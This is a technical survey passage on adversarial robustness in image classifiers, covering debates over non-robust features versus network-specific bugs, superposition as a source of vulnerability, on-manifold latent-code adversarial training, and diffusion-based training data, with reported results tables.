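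### Perturbations that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fool a network without containing useful features. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack, called f, and ten more networks f₁ to f₁₀ that differed only in their random starting weights. For an image with true class y and target class t, he used a modified form of PGD to minimise

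L(f, x + δ, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x + δ, y).

The first term pushes f towards an incorrect target class, and the second keeps the other ten networks' predictions correct. A pattern that really indicated the target class would probably affect all eleven networks, so the second term discourages it.

He then repeated the mislabelled-image experiment, using the next class in the list as each image's target. In the table below, "shifted" accuracy is the share of images that the network assigns to the class after the true one. A network learns to answer this way if it relies on the visible content of the mislabelled images. He used budgets of 8/255 under the ℓ∞ rule and 2.5 under the ℓ2 rule. The ℓ2 budget is five times the one Ilyas and colleagues used.

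| Attack | Fools the original network | Fools a fresh network | Retrained network, true labels | Retrained network, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fool the original network almost as often as ordinary adversarial perturbations do, but they hardly ever fool another network, and a network trained on them learns nothing useful about the true classes. So a network has weaknesses specific to it that are enough for an attack, and no longer using any useful non-robust features would not be enough to make the network safe.

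Engstrom and colleagues accept this, saying they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so a network would remain vulnerable even if its accidental faults were fixed. They add that networks trained on their fixed-target images learned more from the non-robust features than from the robust ones. In Nakkiran's replication with PGD, this holds under the ℓ2 rule (33.2% against 27.3%) but not under the ℓ∞ rule (23.7% against 40.4%), so the balance apparently depends on the attack. Still, PGD produced perturbations with useful content in both cases, and Nakkiran needed an extra term to remove it.

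Nakkiran also objects that the definition of a non-robust feature is so broad that every dataset has some. In the two-pixel example with a budget of 0.25, for instance, the fragile classifier's score, x₁ + 5x₂, counts as a useful non-robust feature, although all its usefulness comes from the first pixel, which is robust.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows such mixtures, but argue that their experiment with fixed targets rules them out as the explanation. In such a mixture, the attack reverses only the useless part. The useful part stays with the original class, so a new network would learn to connect it with the wrong label and would fail on the test images. The network in the experiment reached 43.7% accuracy, so the perturbations must have contained something predictive in its own right.

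In a second counterexample, Nakkiran used data with no vulnerable directions. The images are the size of CIFAR-10 images and either all white (+1 in every value) or all black (−1), with random noise of up to 0.1 in each value. One label in ten is wrong. A linear classifier can tell white from black under any ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.9. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a perturbation of 0.01 was enough to change its answer on almost every test image. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to make its scores change very sharply with small differences in the noise. The vulnerability didn't come from a useful feature, and stopping training after one pass through the data left the network robust.

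### Three features in two dimensions

Wrong labels are only one possible source of such accidents. Another is *superposition*, which means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so that their directions overlap. The idea assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activation space, whose coordinates are the outputs of the units in one layer. If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the layer holds the sum h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … . The next layer can read feature j by taking the dot product

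vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i other than j.

The sum is the interference from the other features. It is zero when all the directions are at right angles, but a layer with m dimensions has room for only m such directions. The layer can store more features with little interference as long as most features are absent from most inputs, because few terms of the sum then matter at once. But an attacker can slightly activate many features together, in a combination that never occurs in real data.

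An example with three features in two dimensions comes from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Let the features be the evidence for "cat", "dog" and "truck", with the directions

cat = (1, 0), dog = (0, 1), truck = (1, −1)/√2.

The right answer is the class with the most evidence, and the model's score for a class is the dot product of h with that class's direction. The rest of this example is a calculation on their set-up. Suppose an input has dog evidence of 0.6 and no evidence for the other two classes. The scores are 0.6 for dog, 0 for cat and −0.42 for truck, so the model is right. The cat score minus the dog score is

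cat evidence − dog evidence + √2 × truck evidence.

Truck evidence should be irrelevant to whether something is a cat or a dog, yet it has the largest weight. An attacker can make the two scores equal by raising the cat evidence by 0.15, lowering the dog evidence by 0.15 and raising the truck evidence by 0.21. This perturbation has a length of only 0.30 and leaves the evidence clearly favouring dog. If each feature had its own dimension, the shortest perturbation from dog to cat would have a length of 0.42 and would make the cat evidence equal to the dog evidence, so the attacker could change the model's answer only by changing the right answer as well.

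The weakness depends on the arrangement. Stevinson and colleagues compare the original arrangement with one in which truck lies at (1, 1)/√2. Truck evidence then raises the cat and dog scores equally, so it cannot help an attacker make the model mistake a dog for a cat, although truck now overlaps more with dog. A better arrangement puts the three directions 120° apart. Every overlap is then −½, the interference cancels in every comparison, and the model ranks the classes exactly by their evidence. This removes the weakness without reducing clean accuracy. But in a linear model, the overlaps can all be equal only if the classes outnumber the dimensions by at most one. With more classes than that, some irrelevant evidence must affect some comparisons.

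### Changing the amount of superposition in toy models

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tests whether superposition causes vulnerability. It uses a toy model from Elhage et al. (2022) that compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units, h = Wx, and then approximates the input as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The model has no classes, so the attacker tries to make the reconstruction as bad as possible.

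Such a model stores more features when they are sparse, meaning that each is usually zero. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models, varying how often each feature was present from always in one model to 10% of the time in another, and attacked each model with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where the models stored features in pairs that point in opposite directions. Changing the sparsity also changes the data, which complicates the comparison, though Gorton and Lewis expect this to hide part of the effect rather than create it.

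Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse by training models on an equal mixture of clean and perturbed inputs. These models stored fewer features per hidden unit than ordinary models, with about half as much mean interference between different features. They were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are more robust than others, which fits the three-feature example.

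Stevinson and colleagues used a toy classifier, which is closer to the question of clean and robust accuracy. Each input value is evidence for one of k classes, and the right answer is the class with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input into m dimensions with a matrix Wₑ, then computes a score for each class c as the dot product with a vector w_c. They prove that the best ℓ2 perturbation for raising the score of target class t relative to source class s is

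δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s).

The vector w_t − w_s is the direction in the compressed space that most quickly favours the target class over the source class, and multiplying it by Wₑᵀ maps it back to the input. Each input value therefore changes in proportion to the dot product of its stored direction with w_t − w_s, even if that value is evidence for a third class.

The perturbations that PGD found closely matched the direction given by this formula. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. But this is weak evidence about superposition. The formula is the Cauchy–Schwarz result for a linear classifier and holds whether or not the features overlap, so PGD should find roughly this direction in any linear network.

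Their comparisons between different amounts of superposition are more informative. The table shows robust accuracy for an ℓ2 budget of 0.2.

| Size of the compressed space | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

When each class had its own dimension, Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts at any budget they tried. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the model's answer but not the right answer. A network without superposition can solve this task by ranking the evidence exactly, so an attacker has no such errors to find. (The figures for one class per dimension are below 100%, probably because they include perturbations that change the right answer.) Real images don't come with a list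 of the evidence for each class, so the result may not hold for them.

The toy classifier also suggests that attacks may transfer between networks because the networks arrange their features in similar ways. Ilyas and colleagues had treated transfer as a sign that networks learn the same useful features. They trained five network designs on their mislabelled images and found that the original attacks most often fooled the designs that learned most from those images. Stevinson and colleagues varied the correlations between the toy inputs. Only 5% of attacks transferred when the inputs were independent, because networks with different random starts arranged their features differently, but 98% transferred when strong correlations forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement. Transfer therefore does not settle which account is right.

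Gorton and Lewis suggest, but did not test, that interference could also explain the mislabelled images, because the attacks activate combinations of features that are useful in themselves. In the three-feature example, the perturbation towards cat contains some cat evidence that a new network could learn from.

### Signs of interference in image networks

The evidence from real networks is less direct because nobody can yet control superposition throughout one. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer of 2 to 10 dimensions just before the ten class scores. From the weights of the final layer, they predicted how an attack from one class to another would affect the scores of the other eight classes. The average correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.89 with 2 dimensions and 0.16 with 10. Interference in the final layer therefore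 shapes the perturbations when the layer is narrow.

But widening the layer from 2 to 10 dimensions raised robust accuracy only from 11.5% to 13.8% with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, while clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Accuracy on blurred and noisy images also rose, which Stevinson and colleagues take as a sign that the vulnerability doesn't come from a general lack of capacity. The small gain in robust accuracy also suggests that interference between classes in the last layer isn't the main reason these networks are vulnerable. Interference in earlier layers may matter more, and so may useful non-robust features. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

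Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. They estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis argue that this indicates less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training makes the activations vary mainly along a few directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct regardless of how the features overlap.

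They also found that PGD increased the average number of active autoencoder features in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351, which is what we would expect from an attack that exploits many small overlaps. But a one-step attack increased the number only to 128, so at least some attacks don't produce this pattern in the last stage.

### Which features does adversarial training drop?

Gorton and Lewis found that adversarial training reduces superposition in toy models but didn't explain why. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) connects their result with that of Ilyas and colleagues by proposing that adversarial training makes a network discard its non-robust features. Under this explanation, the remaining features overlap less because there are fewer to store in the same space.

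Elimadi used the same toy model, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, and counted a feature as dropped if its column in the weight matrix W had almost zero length. At four levels of sparsity between 0.78 and 0.90, the adversarially trained models dropped more features than the ordinary ones. To find out which features were dropped, Elimadi multiplied 30 of them by 6 to make them strong and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them faint, with the faint ones representing non-robust features. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at every level of sparsity, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels.

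The match is perfect, but the set-up makes it very likely. The attack's budget was a tenth of the average input's length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4 for these data. A faint feature is never larger than 0.2, so the attacker can overwhelm it completely, while a strong feature is about 5 or 6 when present. Dropping the faint features also adds very little to the model's error, because losing a strong feature produces 900 times the squared error of losing a faint one with the same value before scaling.

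Elimadi also reports that the dropped features had higher interference than the remaining ones, and suggests this as a second reason for dropping them. This reason is less convincing because Elimadi rescaled the weights before measuring interference. A dropped feature's weights are close to zero, so their direction after rescaling may mean little.

Elimadi's model has no classes, so "non-robust" here describes how faint a feature is, not whether it predicts a label. Giving up these features loses only their faint values. In the Tsipras model, the non-robust features are also faint, but giving them up lowers clean accuracy because together they predict the label.

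If Elimadi's explanation holds for real networks, adversarial training would reduce interference by discarding features, and clean accuracy would fall by whatever those features had contributed beyond the remaining ones. Finding less interference after training therefore wouldn't show that the network became robust without losing clean accuracy. Rearranging the features, as in the three-feature example, could reduce the harm from interference without this loss.

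Gorton and Lewis expect a trade-off for a different reason. Superposition lets a network act like a much larger one, so a network that has to avoid it can do less with the same number of units. The resulting drop in clean accuracy should shrink as networks get wider, because more features can then have their own directions. But the drop from giving up non-robust features should not shrink, because extra width doesn't stop an attacker from reversing a faint pattern in the image. Adversarially training networks of increasing width on the same data could therefore help separate the two effects, provided the wider networks have less superposition. Stevinson and colleagues doubt they would, since larger networks also tend to learn more features.

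## What happens when training perturbations must still look like real data?

Ordinary adversarial training lets the attacker change any pixel, so the network learns partly from images that no camera would produce. Several research groups have instead restricted the attacker to perturbations that keep the image on the data manifold, meaning that it still looks like real data. This section calls such perturbations "semantic", regardless of how they change the class scores. Training on them often raises clean accuracy but gives the network almost no robustness to ordinary pixel attacks.

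### Perturbing a code instead of pixels

An on-manifold attack needs a description of the manifold, which usually comes from a generative model, a network trained to produce images like those in its training set. Its decoder turns a list of numbers, the latent code z, into an image dec(z), and an encoder finds a code for a given image. In a good model, a small change to the code alters a property such as slant, thickness or pose, and the image still looks real.

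To perturb an image x, the attacker encodes it as z = enc(x), adds a vector ζ to the code and decodes the sum. He finds ζ by projected gradient descent, with gradients running back through the classifier and the decoder, and keeps every entry of ζ within a bound η. The two kinds of adversarial training look for

pixels: min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

latent codes: min over θ of E [ max over ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η of L(dec(z + ζ), y; θ) ].

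The budgets ε and η are not comparable, because ε is measured in pixel brightness while the units of η depend on the generative model. A small change to the code can also alter many pixels a lot.

The two-pixel example shows why latent training can't protect against pixel attacks. The second pixel is 0 in every real image, so a perfect decoder never changes it. The classifier's weight on that pixel is therefore always multiplied by zero during latent training. A classifier that starts with the fragile weights (1, 5) keeps the 5 unless the training also penalises large weights. Training on pixel perturbations would shrink that weight because they can change the second pixel.

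### Ordinary attacks leave the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) ran the main study of on-manifold training, *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They built a dataset called FONTS so that they would know the manifold exactly. A program generates its images by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, so the program itself serves as the decoder. They also used EMNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CelebA (photographs of faces, which the networks sorted into male and female). For these three, they approximated the manifold by training a separate VAE-GAN for each class. A VAE-GAN combines an encoder and decoder with a third network that learns to tell generated images from real ones.

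They attacked ordinary networks with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, about ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. For each adversarial image from FONTS, they then searched for the nearest image on the manifold, keeping the letter and typeface fixed. The nearest image was almost always the original, so the distance to the manifold was about the same as the length of the perturbation. This means the perturbation had left the manifold nearly at right angles. On EMNIST, where the manifold is unknown, they approximated it with the subspace spanned by the differences between the image and its 50 nearest neighbours, and found the same thing.

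Stutz and colleagues argue that this happens because a well-trained network has a loss close to zero on real images, so the loss hardly changes along the manifold near any of them. If a function is constant along a surface, its gradient has no component along that surface. PGD follows the gradient, so it moves away from the manifold at right angles.

The measurement is weaker evidence for this argument than it seems, because a random perturbation would also leave the manifold at nearly a right angle. With letter and typeface fixed, a FONTS image has 784 pixels but can vary in only six ways. By the √(k/d) rule for random directions, a random perturbation would have a component along those six directions of about 9% of its length, and its distance from the manifold would be 99.6% of its length. For the 50-dimensional subspace on EMNIST, the distance would still be 97%. (These figures treat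 the manifold as flat near the image.) So the attacks are clearly not on-manifold perturbations, but the measurement could come out this way even if their directions were unrelated to the manifold.

Adversarial examples on the manifold exist too. Stutz and colleagues count an image x̃ as one only if the network gets it wrong while the original class y remains the most probable under the true data distribution:

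p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′.

On FONTS, these examples were shifted or rotated letters. On the other datasets, the attack removed details such as the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples and usually changed the pixels more.

### Clean accuracy rises when the generative model is good

Stutz and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks for each training set size. With more training images, both test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell. The two were closely related on FONTS and EMNIST and less closely on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated images were further from real ones. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness is "essentially generalization". An on-manifold adversarial example is a plausible image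 that the network gets wrong, so it is an ordinary test error on an image that the test set happened not to contain.

If that is right, training on these examples should improve clean accuracy. It did on FONTS, especially with few training images, and the benefit remained when learned VAE-GANs replaced the true manifold. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and faded on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, where the VAE-GANs approximated the images less well.

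The generative models probably caused this, not the datasets. In another experiment, Stutz and colleagues used no generative model and let the attacker choose how to shift, shear, scale and rotate each training image. This restored the gain on both EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and it worked better than choosing the same transformations at random. Random changes to the latent code didn't help much either. So in these experiments the network benefited from the search for difficult images, not just from seeing more varied ones.

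The gain also depended on having a separate generative model for each class. A model trained only on 5s should decode any nearby code into some kind of 5, so the label stays correct. A model trained on all the digits puts them in one latent space, where a step away from a 5 can produce a 6. The classifier would then be trained to call that 6 a 5. When Stutz and colleagues used a single model for all classes, they cut the latent budget from 0.3 to 0.1 to limit this problem, but clean accuracy was still slightly lower than with ordinary training. Keeping images plausible isn't enough, because a perturbation can stay on the manifold and still follow the signal direction into another class.

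Class-specific models are still in use. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) trains one generator per class on a classifier's internal features instead of on images, then freezes the generators and penalises the classifier when its features for an attacked image drift from those typical of the class. The method is meant for datasets where some classes have very few images.

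A poor approximation also weakens the conclusions about robustness. On-manifold adversarial examples are defined in terms of the true class probabilities, which nobody knows for photographs. If the decoder produces an odd-looking face and the network misclassifies it, the cause may be a gap in what the network has learned or only a fault in the decoder. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that most of their on-manifold examples from CelebA were not very realistic.

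### How much of the trade-off is a shortage of data?

Stutz and colleagues also argue that clean accuracy and robustness to pixel attacks need not conflict. When they trained ordinary networks on more images, clean accuracy rose and the success rate of pixel attacks hardly changed. But in their tests with multi-layer perceptrons, the success rate was close to 100% throughout, so it could hardly have risen. The trade-off also mainly concerns what happens when a network becomes robust, and these networks never did.

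Stutz and colleagues found that with pixel-based adversarial training on FONTS, a ResNet-13 needed 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the clean accuracy of ordinary training. They think this happens because adversarial examples tend to leave the manifold. The network has to learn how to treat noise-like patterns as well as recognise letters, which takes more images.

On this account, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy partly because there isn't enough data. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, no amount of data removes the conflict. Stutz and colleagues object that the attacker in that model changes which class is more probable, so the attacked inputs don't meet their definition of an adversarial example. FONTS is an easy case for the data explanation, though, because a program can generate unlimited correctly labelled letters. Extra images would also improve an ordinarily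 trained network, so with equal data the gap in clean accuracy closes only when more data would barely help ordinary training.

Training on a mix of pixel and latent perturbations gave higher clean accuracy than training on pixel perturbations alone, but lower robustness to pixel attacks. The mixture therefore moved the network to a different point on the same trade-off curve.

### ImageNet pictures on an artificial manifold

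These experiments used small and mostly simple images. Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, tested the idea on more detailed images. To avoid a poor approximation, they changed the images to fit the generative model. They started with 69,480 training photographs and 7,200 test photographs from ten broad ImageNet classes, and trained StyleGAN, a generative model for detailed images, on the training set. They then searched for the latent code that best reproduced each photograph and replaced the photograph with the image StyleGAN generated from that code. Every image in the resulting dataset, On-Manifold ImageNet, lies exactly on StyleGAN's manifold.

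Their method, Dual Manifold Adversarial Training (DMAT), sums the pixel and latent objectives. At each step, the network trains on one copy of an image with a pixel perturbation and another with a latent perturbation. They trained ResNet-50 networks with a pixel budget of 4/255 and a latent budget of 0.02, and tested them with 50-step pixel and latent attacks.

| Training perturbations | Clean accuracy | Robust, pixel attack | Robust, latent attack |
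|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Pixel, 5 steps | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| Latent, 1 step | 80.77% | 0.03% | 20.19% |
| Latent, 5 steps | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| Both (DMAT) | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

Latent training raised clean accuracy by 3.4 or 6.1 points but gave essentially no protection against pixel attacks, as in the two-pixel example. Pixel training slightly lowered clean accuracy and gave little protection against latent attacks.

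The table also complicates the claim that on-manifold robustness is just generalisation. The ordinary network labels three quarters of the test pictures correctly, yet a latent attack fools it on nearly every one, so accuracy on test pictures doesn't guarantee accuracy on the plausible pictures near them. The two latent-trained networks also show a small trade-off on the manifold. Training with the stronger attack added 7.3 points of robustness to latent attacks but lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points. One possible reason is that Lin and colleagues used one StyleGAN for all ten classes, so a stronger latent perturbation may sometimes have changed the correct label.

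Compared with pixel training, DMAT gained 4.7 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.0 point against the 50-step pixel attack. It lost 2.1 points when Lin and colleagues counted a picture as wrong if any of three pixel attacks succeeded. Both losses were smaller than the gain in clean accuracy. Robust accuracy fell further when they added latent perturbations to TRADES, a form of adversarial training that combines the loss on clean images with a penalty for changing the prediction under attack. Clean accuracy rose from 69.88% to 73.17%, while robust accuracy against pixel attacks fell from 46.06% to 42.57%.

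Gains of this size also depend on how well the baseline was trained. A follow-up paper by some of the same researchers reports that TRADES reached 72.34% clean and 47.76% robust accuracy on the same dataset and type of network. Compared with that result, the latent perturbations would add only 0.8 points of clean accuracy and remove 5.2 points of robust accuracy. The ordinary network's clean accuracy of 74.72% is also rather low for ten broad classes. The network had at most 20 passes through about 70,000 pictures, so other ways of adding variety to the training data might have improved its accuracy too.

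Lin and colleagues also tested the networks on the original photographs, which lie off StyleGAN's manifold. The pixel-trained network reached 71.08% clean and 37.32% robust accuracy, and DMAT reached 74.72% and 34.63%. The ordinary network's clean accuracy fell to 67.21%, but it had trained on StyleGAN's versions of the photographs. Without a comparison to an ordinary network trained on the photographs themselves, it is unclear whether DMAT still improves clean accuracy over ordinary training when the data are real.

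### Attacking pixels and codes together

StyleGAN can't reproduce most photographs exactly. Lau, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses*, avoided this by using a normalising flow, a generative model G that can also run backwards. Every image x has an exact code G⁻¹(x), and decoding it returns the same image. Their attack perturbs the code by λ and the pixels by δ at the same time:

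x̃ = G(G⁻¹(x) + λ) + δ.

Lau and colleagues combine this with mixup, which blends two images and their labels in the same proportions. They blend the images first and then attack the blend, because perturbing the images before blending them, as an earlier method did, can weaken the attack.

They describe the flow as satisfying an "exact manifold assumption", but "exact" means something different here than it does for FONTS. An invertible flow has as many latent dimensions as the image has pixel values, so every image has a code, even pure noise, and there is no low-dimensional surface to stay on. The latent budget makes some changes easier than others, but it doesn't rule out off-manifold directions.

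The next table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.69% | 0.00% |
| Pixel perturbations, 8/255 | 84.15% | 44.71% |
| Pixel perturbations, 16/255 | 68.91% | 47.32% |
| DMAT | 82.77% | 34.08% |
| TRADES | 82.86% | 48.87% |
| Joint perturbations, with a GAN | 76.43% | 43.10% |
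| Joint perturbations, with a flow | 82.75% | 47.47% |
| Full method, with a flow and mixup | 83.16% | 47.58% |

DMAT did worse than plain pixel training on both measures here, although it had gained clean accuracy on On-Manifold ImageNet. Lau and colleagues attribute its loss of robustness to inexact reconstruction, and a direct comparison supports them. Replacing the flow with a GAN (StyleGAN is one) lowered clean accuracy by 6.3 points and robust accuracy by 4.4. The network had been trained on slightly inaccurate versions of the images and was then tested on the real ones.

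On CIFAR-10, the full method is 2.9 points more robust than plain pixel training and 1.0 point less accurate on clean images. Training with a pixel budget of 16/255 gives about the same robustness but only 68.91% clean accuracy, so the joint perturbations do more than make the attack stronger. But TRADES, which perturbs only pixels, does about as well as the full method, with clean accuracy 0.3 points lower and robust accuracy 1.3 points higher. The latent perturbations therefore don't improve on a good pixel-based method on this dataset.

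The results on On-Manifold ImageNet are better. The full method reached 73.72% clean accuracy, 50.85% under the 50-step pixel attack and 23.92% under the latent attack, compared with 72.34%, 47.76% and 10.04% for TRADES. Improvement on all three measures means a better trade-off curve, if it holds under stronger attacks. Lau and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack on this dataset, and some of the improvement may come from mixup. The method's clean accuracy is still 4.2 points below that of DMAT, which is much less robust to pixel attacks.

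Lau and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 without the pixel perturbation, aiming only to improve clean accuracy. This raised it from 95.2% to 96.9%, but mixup alone reached 95.9%. An earlier method that adversarially perturbed a flow's latent codes reached 96.6%, and its random version reached 96.3%. Most of that method's gain therefore came from variety in the training images, and searching for difficult ones added only 0.3 points. Stutz and colleagues, by contrast, found that random latent perturbations helped little. Their VAE-GAN method lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 94.2%, a point below ordinary training, which again suggests that a poor generative model can cancel the benefit.

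### Diffusion models

Stutz and colleagues expected the gain from on-manifold training to grow as generative models improved. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step, produce far more realistic pictures than VAE-GANs. The starting noise can serve as the latent code.

The closest recent counterpart to on-manifold training is *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025). It perturbs a diffusion model's starting noise so that a detector of AI-generated images misclassifies the resulting image, then trains the detector on such images. The detector's generalisation score rose from 79.19 to 94.63, a much larger gain than from training on pixel perturbations. This fits the earlier results, but the task is unusual because the detector has to recognise generated images. The diffusion model's outputs are therefore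 genuine examples of one of the detector's classes rather than approximations to photographs.

*ED-SAM* (2024) applies a similar idea to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The method shifts an image's code in a diffusion model and decodes the result, to make CLIP work better on unfamiliar kinds of data. Neither paper tests whether an object classifier becomes more accurate on clean images while also resisting pixel attacks.

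Diffusion models can also produce attacks that pixel training doesn't defend against. *NatADiff* (2025) uses one to generate natural-looking images that fool classifiers, and reports that adversarially trained networks had no meaningful protection against them. Similarly, Lin and colleagues' pixel-trained network correctly classified only 7.23% of images under a latent attack.

Other methods generate useful training images without searching for the worst case near a particular image. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) steers a diffusion model towards images the classifier is unsure about. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, validation accuracy rose each time the method added new images like these to the training set. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) makes variants of the images that a network is slow to learn, and reports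 accuracy gains on datasets up to the size of ImageNet. Both methods suggest that difficult but realistic images can still improve clean accuracy on larger datasets. But neither limits how far an image may change, so they don't isolate the effect of a perturbation's direction.

At ImageNet scale, diffusion models have contributed to robustness mainly by supplying extra pictures for pixel-based adversarial training. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) tested this with 4 million generated pictures and added a second use of diffusion models, which they call representation alignment. While the classifier trains on an attacked picture, an extra loss term pulls its internal features towards those that a frozen diffusion model computes from the unattacked picture. The table shows their ImageNet results, with robust accuracy measured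 under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255.

| Network | Adversarial training on | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | Real pictures | 71.91% | 49.40% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Real and generated pictures | 74.40% | 54.34% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Real and generated pictures, with alignment | 76.30% | 56.42% |
| ViT-B/16 | Real pictures | 73.75% | 51.62% |
| ViT-B/16 | Real and generated pictures | 74.67% | 54.88% |
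| ViT-B/16 | Real and generated pictures, with alignment | 76.86% | 55.53% |

Clean and robust accuracy rose together in both networks, so the whole trade-off curve improved. We would expect this if a shortage of data causes part of the loss in clean accuracy that comes with robustness, as Stutz and colleagues found on FONTS. On CIFAR-10, the generated pictures help even though the diffusion model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. A WideResNet-28-10 reached 91.12% clean and 63.35% robust accuracy with 1 million generated pictures, and 92.44% and 67.31% with 20 million, though the second network also trained for six times as many epochs. Even without generated pictures, alignment raised a WideResNet-34-10 from 84.62% to 89.18% clean accuracy and from 55.27% to 57.71% robust accuracy.

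In all these experiments, the generated pictures lie on or near the manifold, but the perturbations are ordinary pixel perturbations. No published test seems to have used a diffusion model to produce the perturbations themselves on the full 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so we don't know whether the gain in clean accuracy from on-manifold training holds at that scale. Such a test would have to keep each picture in its class while the attacker changes its latent code. Conditioning the diffusion model on the class label would help, but it wouldn't guarantee that the decoded picture still belongs to the class.

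## Can weakness to noise-like perturbations be removed without losing accuracy?

Training on perturbed latent codes gives little protection against pixel attacks because it does not change the network's response to off-manifold directions. A defender could instead try to remove only that response. Removing it does not lower clean accuracy if the directions carry no information about the class, but does if the classifier needs them to tell the classes apart and the attacker can reverse them within the budget. In this section, "noise-like" directions include both those that leave the data manifold and those in which real data vary only slightly, which some authors also call off-manifold.

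### Weights that training never changes

The two-pixel example shows how such a weakness can survive training. The second pixel is 0 in every image, so gradient descent never changes the fragile classifier's weight of 5 on it. With the usual logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), each example changes the weights in proportion to y·x, whose second entry is always 0.

Suppose training starts from the weights (1, 5) with a step size of 0.1. The first weight reaches 5 after about 1,500 steps, and an attacker then has to change the second pixel by 1 instead of 0.2. But the loss is now small, so the first weight grows more and more slowly. It takes about 220,000 steps to reach 10 and 33 million to reach 15. Training would eventually make the leftover weight negligible in comparison, but it would take impractically long.

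Penalising large weights works much faster. If the loss includes the term (λ/2)‖w‖² with λ = 0.01, each step also multiplies both weights by 0.999. After 5,000 steps, the second weight has shrunk to 0.03, while the first has settled at about 3.4, where the gradient of the data loss balances that of the penalty. The attacker would now have to change the second pixel by about 100, and clean accuracy has stayed at 100% throughout.

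Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that two-layer networks have the same problem. Their inputs have d values but lie in a linear subspace P, which leaves ℓ dimensions at right angles to the data. The network has m hidden units, and training changes only the weights of the first layer. The parts of these weights at right angles to P never receive a gradient, so they keep their random starting values. For an input in P that activates k of the hidden units, the part of the output's gradient at right angles to P has a length of at least

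√(kℓ / 2md)

with probability at least 1 − exp(−ℓ/16).

The gradient is therefore larger when the data fill fewer dimensions. In CIFAR-10, 98 dimensions account for 90% of the variance. If the data lay entirely in those 98 dimensions and half the hidden units were active, the lower bound would be about 0.49. The corresponding upper bound is exactly twice as large.

A large gradient doesn't guarantee a nearby adversarial example, because the gradient can change as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues therefore also proved that there is a single direction at right angles to P in which moving any input in P can change the network's answer, provided the input activates some hidden units favouring the other class. The theorem requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which they describe as a limitation of their proof technique. With 3,072 input values, this allows at most eight hidden units, so the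 theorem explains how the weakness can arise but doesn't cover networks of practical size.

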